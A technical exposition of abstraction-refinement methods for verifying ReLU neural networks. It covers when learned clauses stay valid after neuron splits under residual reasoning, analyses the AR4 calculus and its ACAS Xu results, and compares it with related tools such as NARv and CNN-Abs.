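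In their paper on residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues give two slightly inconsistent rules for renaming literals. When they discuss several refinement steps, they say to replace the literal v with v1 ∨ v2. Applied to rv, this gives the bad clause above. The update rule in their algorithm is narrower. It replaces ¬r with (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2) for an inc neuron, and r with (r1 ∨ r2) for a dec neuron. Since v is inc, that rule doesn't cover the positive literal rv, and it is safest to delete the clause. The narrower rule is the one to implement, though it does nothing about rw, which involves no split neuron. Their guard conditions, which a verifier must check before it uses a stored clause, address such cases.

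### Why over-approximation does not settle the matter

The fact that N' over-approximates N'' does not guarantee that the clauses carry over, because "w inactive" describes different inputs in the two networks. N'' has no violations that N' lacks, and the verifier has shown that N' has none with w inactive. But an input that makes w inactive in N'' may make w active in N', and the verifier's result does not cover that case.

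Elboher and colleagues define over-approximation in terms of the networks' outputs, not the phases of their hidden neurons. For example, a network that outputs 1 for every input also over-approximates N on this box, because N never exceeds 0.5 there. Such a network could have any hidden neurons, so we could infer nothing from their phases about the phases of N's neurons.

The real counterexample (1, 1) also violates the property on N', where the output is 0.85, so its phases in N' satisfy all three clauses. But a verifier working on N'' checks the clauses against the phases in N'', and over-approximation does not limit how much the two sets of phases can differ.

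Facts about inputs, by contrast, carry over without further conditions, because the inputs are the same in both networks. From N' the verifier can conclude that every violation has x1 + x2 above 1.625, and this remains true of N'', where the actual lower limit is 1.9. Even rw can be kept if it is restated as a fact about inputs. In N' it means that x1 + x2 exceeds 0.25, which is true of every real violation. It becomes false only when it is applied to the new w. rz is safe because z's phase depends on the inputs in the same way before and after the split.

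This suggests a general remedy of translating each clause into a constraint on the inputs before discarding N'. In a deep network, however, the inputs that activate a given neuron usually form a complicated region with many pieces. To describe it exactly, the verifier would have to keep the relevant neurons of N' in the query alongside those of N'', so the clause would save less computation.

### A general test

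Let T' be the combination of phases that a clause rules out on N', and let T'' be its translation into the neurons of N''. For rw, both are "w is inactive". For rv, T' is "v is inactive" and T'' is "v1 and v2 are inactive". The translated clause is valid on N'' if the following holds:

Every input that violates the property on N'' and follows T'' there also violates the property on N' and follows T' there.

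Suppose the translated clause were invalid. Then some input would violate the property on N'' and follow T''. By the condition, the same input would violate the property on N' and follow T', which is impossible because the original clause is valid on N'.

The condition holds for rz, since z has the same weighted sum in both networks and N' never outputs less than N''. It fails for rw on (1, 1), which violates the property on both networks but makes w inactive only in N''. It also fails for rv on (1, 1), because v is active there while v1 and v2 are inactive.

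For a clause that is valid on N', the condition is both sufficient and necessary. If some input breaks the condition, that input violates the property on N'' and follows T'', so the translated clause is invalid. Checking the condition exactly is therefore as hard as checking the clause from scratch. The test is useful when a verifier can establish the condition from the structure of the networks alone. The part about violating the property follows from the fact that N' outputs at least as much as N''. The verifier can check the remaining part, about the phases, one literal at a time.

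The table below shows the result of splitting an inc neuron v into v1 and v2. The result follows from the merge rule, assuming that the verifier undoes its most recent merge and that the values arriving at v are never negative.

| Phase in N'' | Phase needed in N' on the same input | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Either phase of a neuron in an earlier layer, or of another neuron in v's layer | the same phase | yes |
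| v1 active, or v2 active | v active | yes |
| v1 and v2 both inactive | v inactive | no |
| A later inc neuron active | active | yes |
| A later inc neuron inactive | inactive | no |
| A later dec neuron inactive | inactive | yes |
| A later dec neuron active | active | no |

If v is a dec neuron, "active" and "inactive" swap in the second and third rows. A later neuron with no path from v, such as t in the example, keeps both phases. A verifier may keep a clause when every phase in T'' is of a guaranteed kind. Otherwise, it should drop the clause or look for a better argument for keeping it.

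A check of this kind sometimes rejects a valid clause. For example, (rz ∨ rw) is weaker than rz and therefore valid on N''. It rules out z and w both being inactive. On the input (0.5, 0.5) both are inactive in N'', but in N' the weighted sum of w is 1.5, so w is active. The literal check fails, even though this input is harmless because its output is 0. Rejecting the clause only leads to some repeated search.

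The check also works better on clauses with few unnecessary literals. Suppose that the verifier splits N' on v, then w, then z, tries the inactive phase first each time, and records the whole trail whenever a branch fails. (The implementation of Elsaleh and colleagues does not require minimal conflicts either.) When it refutes the branch with z inactive, it records (¬rv ∨ ¬rw ∨ rz), although rz alone would do. The longer clause rules out v active, w active and z inactive, which are all of a guaranteed kind, so it remains valid after the split. But if the verifier translates ¬rv as (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2), the new clause is useless outside (0, 0), because it only applies when v1 and v2 are both active, and they never are there. The clause rz would have solved the query without a split.

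The second row of the table allows a better translation. One active refined neuron is enough to make v active, so the verifier can replace the long clause with two, (¬r1 ∨ ¬rw ∨ rz) and (¬r2 ∨ ¬rw ∨ rz). Each applies when its refined neuron and w are both active. They are still much weaker than rz, because w is inactive on every real violation.

The verifier has to repeat the check at each split, and the result depends heavily on which layer it splits. A split in the last hidden layer leaves the phases of all earlier layers unchanged, so clauses about those layers don't need checking. A split in the first hidden layer may change the phase of almost any neuron after it. A clause then fails the check if it rules out a combination in which a later inc neuron is inactive or a later dec neuron is active, unless the verifier can show that the split does not affect that neuron.

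## Residual reasoning: reusing clauses after a split under guard conditions

A verifier can often determine from the structure of two networks which clauses remain valid after a split. In 2022 Elboher and colleagues built such a check into the Marabou verifier. They call the method residual reasoning, a term from automata-based verification for using one query's results to speed up the next. The plain abstraction scheme uses the verifier as a black box, but residual reasoning requires a developer to modify the verifier so that it records case splits and cuts its search short.

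### The stored formula Γ

The method passes a formula Γ to the verifier with each query. Γ is a conjunction of clauses over the phase variables. The verifier adds clauses to Γ while checking N' and uses them to avoid case splits when it later checks N''.

Elboher and colleagues state in their Lemma 1 that unit propagation with Γ is sound if Γ is valid for the query on N''.

The lemma does not provide a way to find valid clauses, and how to find them depends on how the abstraction works. For the scheme that merges and splits neurons, we begin with a small example.

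### The running example

This example uses the network with a threshold of 14 from the earlier discussion of spurious counterexamples. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers. N' merges two pairs of neurons in the second hidden layer. The first pair, v1 and v2, becomes the neuron v. While checking N', the verifier finds that no violating input makes v active. It then finds the spurious counterexample (0, 1), which makes v inactive, so it splits v and leaves the other pair merged.

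Elboher and colleagues derive the clause (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2) from the refuted branch. The clause means that no violating input of N'' makes both v1 and v2 active. If there were such an input, it would also violate the property on N', because N' never outputs less than N''. The first hidden layer is the same in both networks, so v receives the same values as v1 and v2. The weighted sums of v and v1 are both 3a − b, where a and b are the outputs of two neurons in that layer. Such an input makes v1 active, so it also makes v active, which contradicts the verifier's finding that no violating input of N' makes v active.

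This argument shows, without using v2, that v1 is inactive on every violating input of N'', so the single literal ¬r1 is a valid clause. With ¬r1, a verifier that fixes v1 as active can skip the branch, whereas with the published clause it fixes v2 as inactive and searches the rest of the branch.

### Theorem 1 and its three guards

Theorem 1 extends the example to deeper networks and to dec neurons. Let N'' be the network that results from N' when the verifier undoes its most recent merge, which splits v into v1 and v2. If a guard condition holds, then:

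- if v is inc and the verifier has found the branch with v active to be UNSAT on N', the clause (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2) is valid for the query on N'';
- if v is dec and the verifier has found the branch with v inactive to be UNSAT on N', the clause (r1 ∨ r2) is valid for the query on N''.

The guard condition has three parts.

1. The verifier has made the same case splits on N' and N'' for all neurons in earlier layers and for the other neurons in v's layer.
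2. It has made corresponding splits on v in N' and on v1 and v2 in N''.
3. It has split on every inc neuron in the later layers and set it to active, and on every dec neuron there and set it to inactive.

The guards do not affect which clauses the verifier stores. It checks them only when it wants to use a clause for unit propagation.

"Valid" has a restricted meaning in this theorem because a verifier usually refutes "v active" under other splits. Suppose the refuted trail on N' was "p inactive, v active", where p is a neuron in an earlier layer. This refutation doesn't cover inputs that make p active, so (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2) may be false for some violations of N''. The first guard prevents errors by allowing the clause only where p is inactive.

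A verifier can get the same effect by writing the restriction into the clause, as (rp ∨ ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2). Once the clause covers every split on the refuted trail, unit propagation enforces the first two guards, and only the third needs a separate check.

### Deriving the guards from the kinds of literal

The general test from the worked example reduces the proof to comparing phases. The split does not change neurons in earlier layers or the other neurons in v's layer, so they may have either phase on the trail. If v is inc, the trail may fix v1 and v2 only as active. If v is dec, it may fix them only as inactive. The later layers need a longer argument.

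Suppose v is inc, and let q be an inc neuron in the next layer. The weights w1 and w2 from v1 and v2 to q are then non-negative. In N', q receives (w1 + w2)R(v) from the merged neuron. In N'', it receives w1R(v1) + w2R(v2), which is no larger, so if q is active in N'', it is also active in N'. If q is dec, the weights are non-positive, so its sum in N' is no larger than in N'', and if q is inactive in N'', it is also inactive in N'. If v is dec, the comparison between its value and those of v1 and v2 reverses, and so do the signs of the weights, so the same implications hold.

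In all further layers, an inc neuron has non-negative incoming weights from inc neurons and non-positive ones from dec neurons, so higher inc values and lower dec values both raise its sum. For a dec neuron, the signs are reversed, and both changes lower its sum. The differences between N' and N'' therefore keep their direction from layer to layer, up to the output, which is an inc neuron.

A later inc neuron may therefore appear on the trail only as active, and a later dec neuron only as inactive. In their appendix, Elboher and colleagues prove the theorem in the opposite direction, by assuming that an input breaks some constraint of the refuted trail on N' and showing that it breaks a corresponding constraint on N''.

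### Which later neurons need a fixed phase

As worded, the third guard covers every neuron in the later layers, but the proof uses a later neuron's phase only if the refuted trail fixes that neuron. If the trail does not fix a later neuron q, the verifier has ruled out violations with q active and with q inactive, so the phase of q in N'' does not matter. The guard therefore needs to cover only the later neurons that the trail fixes.

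The appendix is ambiguous on this point because the same line defines the relevant dec neurons both as a subset of those in the later layers and as all of them. The proof that follows uses only constraints on the trail, so it supports the weaker requirement.

The difference is large in practice. After abstraction to saturation, an ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of at most four neurons each, so a neuron in the first hidden layer may have 20 hidden neurons after it. Taken literally, the guard requires one particular combination of their phases out of 2^20, or about a million. But a clause whose trail fixes only v and one of its neighbours needs no condition on those 20 neurons.

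Another passage in the appendix describes an even stricter check, which applies the phase requirement to every layer after the first one in which the verifier has merged neurons. With saturation, that is normally the first hidden layer, so the requirement would cover the second to sixth hidden layers even when v is in the sixth and splitting it cannot change any other hidden neuron.

Even the weaker condition rejects many conflicts a verifier is likely to find. A violation requires a high output, and fixing an inc neuron as inactive helps keep the output low. Many short refutations therefore probably contain an inactive inc neuron or an active dec neuron, the phases the guard rejects in later layers. All three clauses in the worked example came from inactive inc neurons, and only the clause about z, which the split leaves unchanged, survived.

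Some clauses always pass the check. If a trail contains only active inc neurons and inactive dec neurons, every literal has a permitted phase, whichever layer the verifier splits next. With suitable renaming, such a clause remains usable until the verifier has restored the full network.

### Lemma 2, and a stronger clause

The case of the split neuron rests on Lemma 2. Suppose v1 and v2 are inc neurons that receive two values, x1 and x2, neither of them negative. Let v1 have weights a and c, and v2 weights b and d. The merged neuron has the weights max(a, b) and max(c, d). The lemma states that if the merged neuron's weighted sum is negative, at least one of the refined neurons has a negative sum:

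x1·max(a, b) + x2·max(c, d) < 0 implies x1·a + x2·c < 0 or x1·b + x2·d < 0.

Elboher and colleagues prove this by treating the cases where x1 or x2 is zero separately, then comparing x1·a with x1·b. A shorter proof uses the fact that x1 is not negative, so x1·a is at most x1·max(a, b). Likewise, x2·c is at most x2·max(c, d). Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum of v1 is at most the merged sum, which is negative, so the sum of v1 is also negative. The same argument applies to v2.

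The short proof shows that both refined sums are negative, which is more than the lemma claims. For example, suppose v1 has weights (3, −5) and v2 has weights (1, −2), so the merged neuron has weights (3, −2). If the incoming values are 1 and 2, the merged sum is −1, and the refined sums are −7 and −3.

If either refined neuron is active, v is active too. So if the verifier has refuted "v active" on N', then under the guards it may add both ¬r1 and ¬r2 on N'', as two separate clauses. For a dec neuron with "v inactive" refuted, the minimum rule gives r1 and r2 separately. These stronger clauses are a deduction from the merge rule, and Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper contains only the disjunctions. In the 2020 paper, Elboher and colleagues already note the underlying fact that a merged inc neuron's value exceeds those of both original neurons.

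| Phases in N'' | Excluded by (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2) | Excluded by ¬r1 and ¬r2 |
|---|---|---|
| v1 active, v2 active | yes | yes |
| v1 active, v2 inactive | no | yes |
| v1 inactive, v2 active | no | yes |
| v1 inactive, v2 inactive | no | no |

The published clause removes one of the four combinations, while the stronger pair removes three. This applies to the running example, since its proof works with v1 alone.

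Both versions, like the merge rule, require non-negative inputs to the neurons being merged. In the first hidden layer, where inputs can be negative, even the weaker lemma can fail. Let v1 have weights (3, −4) and v2 have weights (−4, 3), so the merged neuron v has weights (3, 3). On the input (−1, −1), v1 and v2 each have a sum of 1 and are active, but v has a sum of −6 and is inactive. Refuting "v active" therefore does not rule out this input, yet the clause (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2) would exclude it. The change of variables that repairs the merge rule also fixes this problem.

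### Clauses that pass through several splits

After saturation, a merged neuron usually stands for many original ones, so a clause about it may go through many splits. Suppose v stands for three inc neurons and the verifier has refuted "v active". Undoing one merge separates the third neuron and turns the clause into (¬r12 ∨ ¬r3), where r12 belongs to the pair that is still merged. Undoing the next merge gives (¬r1 ∨ ¬r2 ∨ ¬r3).

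With k original neurons, this renaming eventually produces a clause of k literals. The clause excludes only one of the 2^k phase combinations, and the verifier can infer nothing from it until k − 1 of the neurons are fixed as active. The stronger rule eventually produces k single-literal clauses, which allow only the combination with all k neurons inactive. An ACAS Xu layer has 50 neurons before preprocessing, and each contributes at most one copy to each of the four label classes, so k can reach 50. A 50-literal clause would hardly ever prune anything, whereas 50 single-literal clauses would fix the phases of a quarter of the neurons in the enlarged layer without a split.

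If each clause contains the full refuted trail, the verifier can do all its checking when a split occurs. It handles each stored clause as follows.

1. If the clause contains ¬r for the split neuron and that neuron is inc, replace the clause by two copies, one with ¬r1 and one with ¬r2 in place of ¬r. For a dec neuron, treat r in the same way. If the clause contains the opposite literal of the split neuron, delete the clause.
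2. Look at the literals of later neurons that the split can influence. Each must be ¬r for an inc neuron or r for a dec neuron. If any is not, delete the clause.
3. Leave all other literals as they are.

The verifier then uses the remaining clauses in ordinary unit propagation, with no guards to test during the search. This procedure follows from the proof above but differs from the published tool, which tests its guards whenever it tries to prune.

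Copying a clause that mentions several merged neurons can produce many clauses. With three inc neurons of ten members each, it would eventually produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A standard technique from propositional logic avoids this. For each merged neuron, the verifier introduces an auxiliary variable s that must be true if any member is active. It keeps a single clause (¬s1 ∨ ¬s2 ∨ ¬s3) and adds (¬ri ∨ s) for each member i of the group that s represents. This requires only 31 clauses, and unit propagation still reaches the same conclusions about the members.

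### The AR4 calculus

Elboher and colleagues added residual reasoning to Reluplex, the algorithm at the core of Marabou, and called the result AR4 ("Abstraction-Refinement with Residual Reasoning for Reluplex"). They present it as a calculus (a set of rules, each describing one permitted step) with a strategy for choosing the next step.

Reluplex keeps a set of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for every variable, a current assignment of values, and a list of ReLU constraints. One rule splits on a neuron by setting the upper bound of its weighted sum to 0, which makes the neuron inactive, or the lower bound to 0, which makes it active. Another rule declares a branch UNSAT when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. A third returns SAT when the current assignment satisfies every constraint.

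AR4 keeps two records besides Γ. The first, Γ_A, lists the merges in order, each as a triple of the merged neuron and its two members. The second, Γ_B, holds the splits on the current branch in negated form. When the verifier sets a neuron inactive, it adds r to Γ_B, and when it sets one active, it adds ¬r. When a branch fails, Γ_B is already the conflict clause, and the verifier adds it to Γ.

Recording clauses this way takes little computation, but each clause then contains the whole trail. Tracing the conflict to its causes, as Isac and colleagues do, should give shorter clauses, which apply in more branches and pass the guards more often.

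AR4 follows the usual refinement loop, with these additions.

1. The verifier merges neurons until saturation and records every merge in Γ_A.
2. It runs Reluplex on the abstract network. After each split and each failed branch, it tries two pruning rules, one for inc neurons and one for dec neurons.
3. After a spurious counterexample, the verifier removes the last merge from Γ_A, renames the literals in Γ, empties Γ_B and runs Reluplex again on the larger network.

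The pruning rules implement Theorem 1. When an inc neuron has been split into v1 and v2, the guards hold, and v1 is active, the first rule sets v2 to inactive. The second rule does the reverse for a dec neuron, setting v2 to active if v1 is inactive. With the stronger clauses, neither rule would require a split on v1.

An implementation should not follow the printed rules literally. The first rule requires the triple (v, v1, v2) to be in Γ_A and the literals ¬r1 and ¬r2 to be in Γ_B. But the refinement step has just deleted that triple, and Γ_B contains only splits on the current branch, so finding the two literals there would mean that v1 and v2 are both active already. An implementation has to store the deleted triple and presumably should look up the literals in Γ.

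### What it costs to undo only the last merge

The 2020 scheme uses the spurious counterexample to decide which group to split. AR4 always undoes the last merge, so the order of merging fixes the order of splitting before the verifier finds any counterexample. If an early merge caused the spurious counterexample, the verifier has to undo every later merge first. It may therefore make many splits that do little for the query before the network is precise enough.

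The restriction keeps the proof valid, because splitting groups in an arbitrary order can raise the output, as in the order-of-merging calculation. But a verifier can also meet the proof's requirements by computing every weight as if it had merged the layers nearest the output first. When it then splits an inc group, neither part has a larger incoming weight than the group had, and the two parts' outgoing weights add up to the group's. When it splits a dec group, neither part has a smaller incoming weight than the group had.

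The derivation of the guards uses no other property of the split. A verifier that adopted this convention could therefore use the counterexample to choose the group and still reuse clauses under the same guards, but its initial network would be coarser. The 2022 experiments do not test whether this tradeoff is worthwhile.

A verifier that follows AR4's rule can preserve more clauses by merging from the first hidden layer towards the last. The first splits then occur in the last hidden layer, where they put no clauses about earlier layers at risk. Merging in this order also gives smaller weights between merged layers, which makes the network tighter. But the imprecision may come from the early layers, which the verifier restores last.

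### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2022

Elboher and colleagues compared AR4 with their own 2020 tool, which starts from scratch after each refinement. They used the 45 ACAS Xu networks with 20 robustness properties and 4 safety properties each, for a total of 1,080 benchmarks. Each run had a two-hour limit. In the table, the first number in each pair is for AR4 and the second is for the 2020 tool.

| | Robustness (900) | Safety (180) | All (1,080) |
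|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 95 / 116 | 7 / 9 | 102 / 125 |
| Solved faster | 160 / 95 | 28 / 24 | 188 / 119 |
| Solved by this tool alone | 26 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 28 / 5 |
| Average search-tree states visited | 6.078 / 7.65 | 3.569 / 4.98 | 5.634 / 7.178 |

AR4 timed out on 18.4% fewer benchmarks and was more often the faster tool. But reuse made little difference on most benchmarks. A benchmark counted as a tie when both tools finished within five seconds of each other. The totals imply that both tools failed on 97 benchmarks and that at least 643 of the others, about 60% of the whole set, were ties.

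The extra bookkeeping also took an average of 82 of the verifier's 885 seconds, a little over 9%, which helps to explain why the 2020 tool still won on 119 benchmarks. Elboher and colleagues suggest watched literals as a remedy. In this technique, common in SAT solvers, the program monitors two literals in each clause and rechecks the clause only when one of them becomes false.

The closest measure of pruning in the experiments is the number of tree states, which fell by 21.5%. Because the number was already low, this saved only about one and a half states per benchmark. The averages also seem to leave out the hardest cases, since the overall figures match the robustness and safety figures only if those are weighted by 805 and 173, the numbers of benchmarks that AR4 solved in the two groups. If so, the comparison omits long searches, where clauses have the most opportunities to prune.

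We also can't credit the whole reduction to the clauses, because AR4 splits neurons in a fixed order, while the 2020 tool can use the counterexample to choose which neurons to split. The two tools may therefore work on different sequences of networks. The published results do not show how often a pruning rule fired or how many clauses the guards rejected. Running AR4 with the pruning rules switched off would separate the effect of reuse from that of the refinement order.

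The small trees are also hard to reconcile with the third guard as worded. A search that visits about six states can't have split on 20 later neurons along one branch. If the tool enforces the guard literally, it can prune only where bounds have already determined most of the later phases, or where few neurons follow the split. It may instead check something closer to the weaker condition, which is all soundness requires. Either way, the results support only the claim that, on these networks, reuse under guards saved more time than it took on the harder benchmarks. They probably understate what sound reuse could achieve, since AR4 stores whole trails and uses the weaker of the two possible clauses.

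### Later work

*On applying residual reasoning within neural network verification* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2024) presents the method again in a software-engineering journal, with an implementation that also extends Marabou. Few researchers seem to have taken up the method. The Hebrew University's publication pages list 11 citations for the conference paper by Elboher and colleagues and 3 for the journal article, and there appears to be no published independent replication of the experiments.

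The clearest later discussion of residual reasoning is in a 2026 paper by Elsaleh and colleagues, which shares an author, Guy Katz, with the original work. They group residual reasoning with methods for networks that change between queries, whereas their own work keeps the network fixed. They also write that nobody had explored reusing lemmas across several runs of a complete branch-and-bound verifier. This may be true for a fixed network, but in 2022 AR4 already carried clauses from one run to the next on networks that changed with every refinement.

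## Other ways to abstract a network, and what each does to learned clauses

The guards in residual reasoning depend on a scheme in which the verifier merges neurons and later splits them. Other schemes remove neurons differently, so different clauses stay valid after a refinement. The papers on these schemes use the verifier as a black box and don't discuss learned clauses, so the conclusions about clauses below are deductions from the constructions, not published results.

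### Freezing a neuron at its bound

NARv, the tool by Liu and colleagues, can merge two neurons or freeze one. To freeze a neuron, it deletes the incoming edges and replaces the neuron's value with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the input box if the neuron is inc, and its lower bound if it is dec, so the network's output cannot fall. NARv then multiplies the constant by each outgoing weight, adds each product to the bias of the neuron at the other end, and deletes the frozen neuron.

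Freezing loses little precision when a neuron's range is narrow, even if no other neuron has similar weights. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the original network outputs 5 on the input (1, 1). Merging two neurons raises this to 15, but freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

The same happens in the worked example with inputs between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.4. The neuron v1 = R(x1 − 2x2) never exceeds 1. If we freeze it at 1, w becomes R(v2 + 0.5) and the largest output is 0.55. Merging v1 and v2 also removes one neuron, but gives a largest output of 0.85.

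NARv estimates each neuron's value by the midpoint of its bounds and picks the neuron with the lowest estimate. The estimated loss from freezing that neuron is the distance between its midpoint and the constant that replaces it. To estimate the loss from a merge, NARv multiplies each merged neuron's midpoint by the relative change in its incoming weights and adds the results. For v1, the estimated loss is 0.5 for freezing and 1 for merging with v2, so NARv would choose freezing. Like the indicator-guided method, NARv tests sample inputs to decide when to stop.

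### Choosing what to restore

After a spurious counterexample, NARv calculates a profit for each step it could undo. For a frozen neuron, the profit is the difference between the constant and the neuron's true value on the counterexample. For a merged neuron, it is the absolute value of

Σ v⁽ᵏ⁾ − v̄,

where v⁽ᵏ⁾ are the true values of the original members and v̄ is the value of the merged neuron. The formula has no brackets, and the sensible reading is to subtract v̄ from each member before adding. Otherwise three identical neurons with the value 4 would score 12 − 4 = 8, although merging them loses nothing. NARv undoes the step with the highest profit and repeats this until the counterexample is gone.

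The dependency graph limits which steps are available. NARv must undo merges in the same group or in adjacent layers in reverse order. It can restore a frozen neuron only after it has undone every merge and freeze in the earlier layers. This is because it calculates all bounds once, on the original network, and these bounds can be wrong while an earlier layer is still abstract.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, let u1 = R(x) and u2 = R(1 − x), and let v = R(u1 + u2). Then v is always 1, and freezing it at 1 loses nothing. If the verifier also merges u1 and u2, the merged neuron is R(x + 1) with an outgoing weight of 2. Restoring v would then raise its value from 1 to at least 2, so this refinement step would make the network coarser.

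### Clauses after a frozen neuron returns

A frozen neuron has no phase, so no clause learned on N' mentions it, and the verifier has no literal to rename when refinement restores the neuron. The other neurons in its layer and those in earlier layers keep their values, as they do after a split.

Restoring a frozen neuron can still change the phase of later neurons. In the example with v1 frozen, the input (0.94, 0.94) gives an output of 0.43 on N' but 0.38 on N, so the counterexample is spurious and v1 must be restored. On N', the weighted sum of w is at least 0.5 for every input, so w is always active and the clause "w must be active" is valid. But after v1 is restored, the clause fails on the real violation (1, 1), just as it did after the split.

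Values move in the same direction here as in a split, so the guards on later neurons apply here too. An inc neuron that returns from its upper bound can only fall, and a dec neuron that returns from its lower bound can only rise.

NARv refines the network in an order poorly suited to reusing learned clauses. Wherever later layers contain frozen neurons, it must restore the earlier layers first, so clauses about the later layers have to be rechecked repeatedly.

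### Results for NARv and a 2025 successor

Liu and colleagues' 2022 experiments compared NARv with both versions of the 2020 scheme on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four perturbation sizes. Each query had a one-hour limit, and Marabou was the underlying verifier throughout.

| Largest perturbation | Solved by NARv | 2020 scheme, indicator-guided | 2020 scheme, saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
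| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |

All three methods solve almost all queries at 0.01, and NARv's advantage appears as the queries get harder. Its final networks had 210 to 271 hidden neurons on average, compared with 300 in the originals and 684 to 887 for the 2020 scheme. Part of this difference comes from preprocessing, which adds fewer neurons in NARv. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of freezing.

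Newer measurements show a smaller gap. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents a tool called ARVerifier and compares it with NARv and the 2020 scheme on 336 queries about ACAS Xu and handwritten digits. All three ran with Verinet, a faster verifier. ARVerifier solved 315 queries, NARv 306 and the 2020 scheme 301. Their total times were about 51,400, 65,200 and 96,800 seconds, so ARVerifier took 21% less time than NARv and 47% less than the 2020 scheme. The paper gives the first figure as 26.64%, which is the extra time NARv needed relative to ARVerifier.

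ARVerifier merges neurons whose ranges overlap, whose values on sample inputs are close, and whose incoming weights are similar. It takes the samples from an adversarial attack, a fast search for inputs that violate a property. Abstraction helped mainly on larger networks. On a network with six hidden layers, ARVerifier combined with the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 16 of 25 hard queries, while α,β-CROWN alone solved 12. On ACAS Xu, ARVerifier was slower, taking 9.52 seconds per query compared with 7.88.

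ARVerifier also merges and splits neurons, so its clauses would need the same guards. It drops NARv's dependency graph to allow more freedom in refinement. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that N' ≥ N'' ≥ N still holds, but they do not prove it, and the earlier calculation with adjacent layers shows that splitting in an arbitrary order can raise the output. Before reusing clauses in ARVerifier, a developer would have to check how it recomputes the weights.

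### Raising the threshold with the output

An abstract network outputs larger values than the original, so the same threshold c is unnecessarily strict for it. *Tighter Abstract Queries*, which Cohen and colleagues presented at the LPAR conference in June 2023, also raises the threshold. If N' exceeds N by at least d on every input in the box, the verifier can check whether N' exceeds c + d. An UNSAT answer then means that N never exceeds c.

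Their tool, CEGARETTE-NN, calculates a lower bound l' on the output of N' and an upper bound u on the output of N, and sets

d = max(0, l' − u).

In the example with x between 20 and 21, N outputs at most 714 and N' outputs between 1,400 and 1,470. So d is 1,400 − 714 = 686, and the threshold rises from 800 to 1,486. N' never reaches 1,486, so the verifier returns UNSAT without refining. When refinement is necessary, the tool splits neurons and recalculates d from scratch. Once refinement has restored N, d is zero and the threshold is c.

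When d is positive, this formula can prove the property only if the upper bound u on N already proves it. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the lower bound l' is at most c + l' − u, so u is at most c. In the example, u is 714, which is below c = 800. The raised threshold can also miss a proof that u provides. With c = 750, the raised threshold would be 1,436, and N' exceeds this at x = 21, so the verifier would refine even though u is below 750.

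Cohen and colleagues report that their tool finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and three digit networks, compared with 1,618 for the 2020 scheme, though it finished fewer on one of the digit networks (529 against 595). The gain depended heavily on how bounds were calculated. On ACAS Xu, the tool finished 397 queries with the crudest method, the same number as the 2020 scheme, and 851 with a more precise one. This fits the deduction that the improvement comes from a good upper bound on N, which a verifier could compare directly with c. The algorithm might achieve more if it bounded the difference between the networks on the same input. In the example, this difference is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720, so the threshold for c = 750 would be 1,470 and the answer UNSAT.

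### Clauses when the threshold moves

The proof behind residual reasoning assumes that every violation on N'' is also a violation on N'. With a fixed threshold, this follows from N' ≥ N'', but it can fail when the threshold changes. Suppose c is 10 and d is 5 for N' and 2 for N'', so the thresholds c + d are 15 and 12. An input on which N' outputs 14 and N'' outputs 13 then violates the property on N'' but not on N'. The guarantee for a clause learned on N' doesn't cover this input, so the clause may be invalid for the query on N'' even if every phase passes the guards.

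We can still reuse clauses if we compare each abstract network with N instead. Any real violation, meaning an input on which N exceeds c, also makes N' exceed the raised threshold c + d, so the input's phases in N' satisfy every clause the verifier learned on N'. If the guards on phases hold, the input's phases in N'' also satisfy the renamed clauses, because the guards compare neuron values and don't depend on the threshold.

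A verifier can then prune with these clauses on N'' without losing any real violation. It may discard inputs that violate the property only on N'', and so return UNSAT for an abstract query that is actually SAT, but this is harmless because the question is about N. Clauses it learns during the pruned search also hold for every real violation, so the same argument applies after the next split.

However, the verifier must drop the usual requirement that a clause be valid for the current query, and require only that real violations satisfy it. A developer who still applies the usual requirement, testing clauses by looking for counterexamples on N'', could reject useful clauses as errors.

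### Fewer calls to the verifier

Early abstract networks are often so coarse that finding a spurious counterexample doesn't require a full verifier. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first runs an adversarial attack on N'. If the attack finds a counterexample that is spurious on N, the tool refines N' and attacks again. It calls the verifier only when the attack fails. This reduces the number of verification rounds, though not necessarily the number of splits.

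On 90 ACAS Xu queries with a three-hour limit, their best configuration solved 62, while the 2020 scheme with saturation solved 41. The average number of verifier calls per query fell from 2.24 to 1.00. An attack produces no clauses because it proves nothing about the branches it doesn't visit. With only one verifier call, there is also no earlier run to learn from, so residual reasoning would not have helped on these queries.

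The experiments also showed that the 2020 tool wrongly reported UNSAT on an abstract network for 28 of the 90 queries. Developers of the 2020 tool and Marabou attributed this to networks with both very small and very large weights. Merging may well produce such networks because it adds outgoing weights together. The final answers happened to be right because the original queries were all UNSAT.

### Cutting edges in convolutional networks

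In a convolutional network, each neuron in a convolution layer reads only a small patch of the preceding layer, and all neurons in the layer share the same weights. A max-pooling layer takes the largest value in each small group of neurons. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-Abs, a tool that uses this sparse structure.

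The tool works as follows.

1. It selects the deepest convolution or max-pooling layer with no fully connected layer before it, and calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron there.
2. It deletes all edges into these neurons and treats them as extra inputs, free to take any values within their bounds.
3. It removes every earlier neuron that no longer has a path to the output.
4. After a spurious counterexample, it restores the edges into one or more of the free neurons, along with the earlier neurons that feed them.

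The method suits convolutional networks because restoring one neuron brings back only the patch it depends on, whereas in a fully connected network it would bring back nearly everything before it. The method also needs no inc or dec labels, since it doesn't push any neuron's value in a particular direction.

The counterexample triggers refinement but does not guide it. Ostrovsky and colleagues instead rank neurons by position in the layer or by values on test images. The best of their five rules favours neurons with high average values on images of the same class as the query image.

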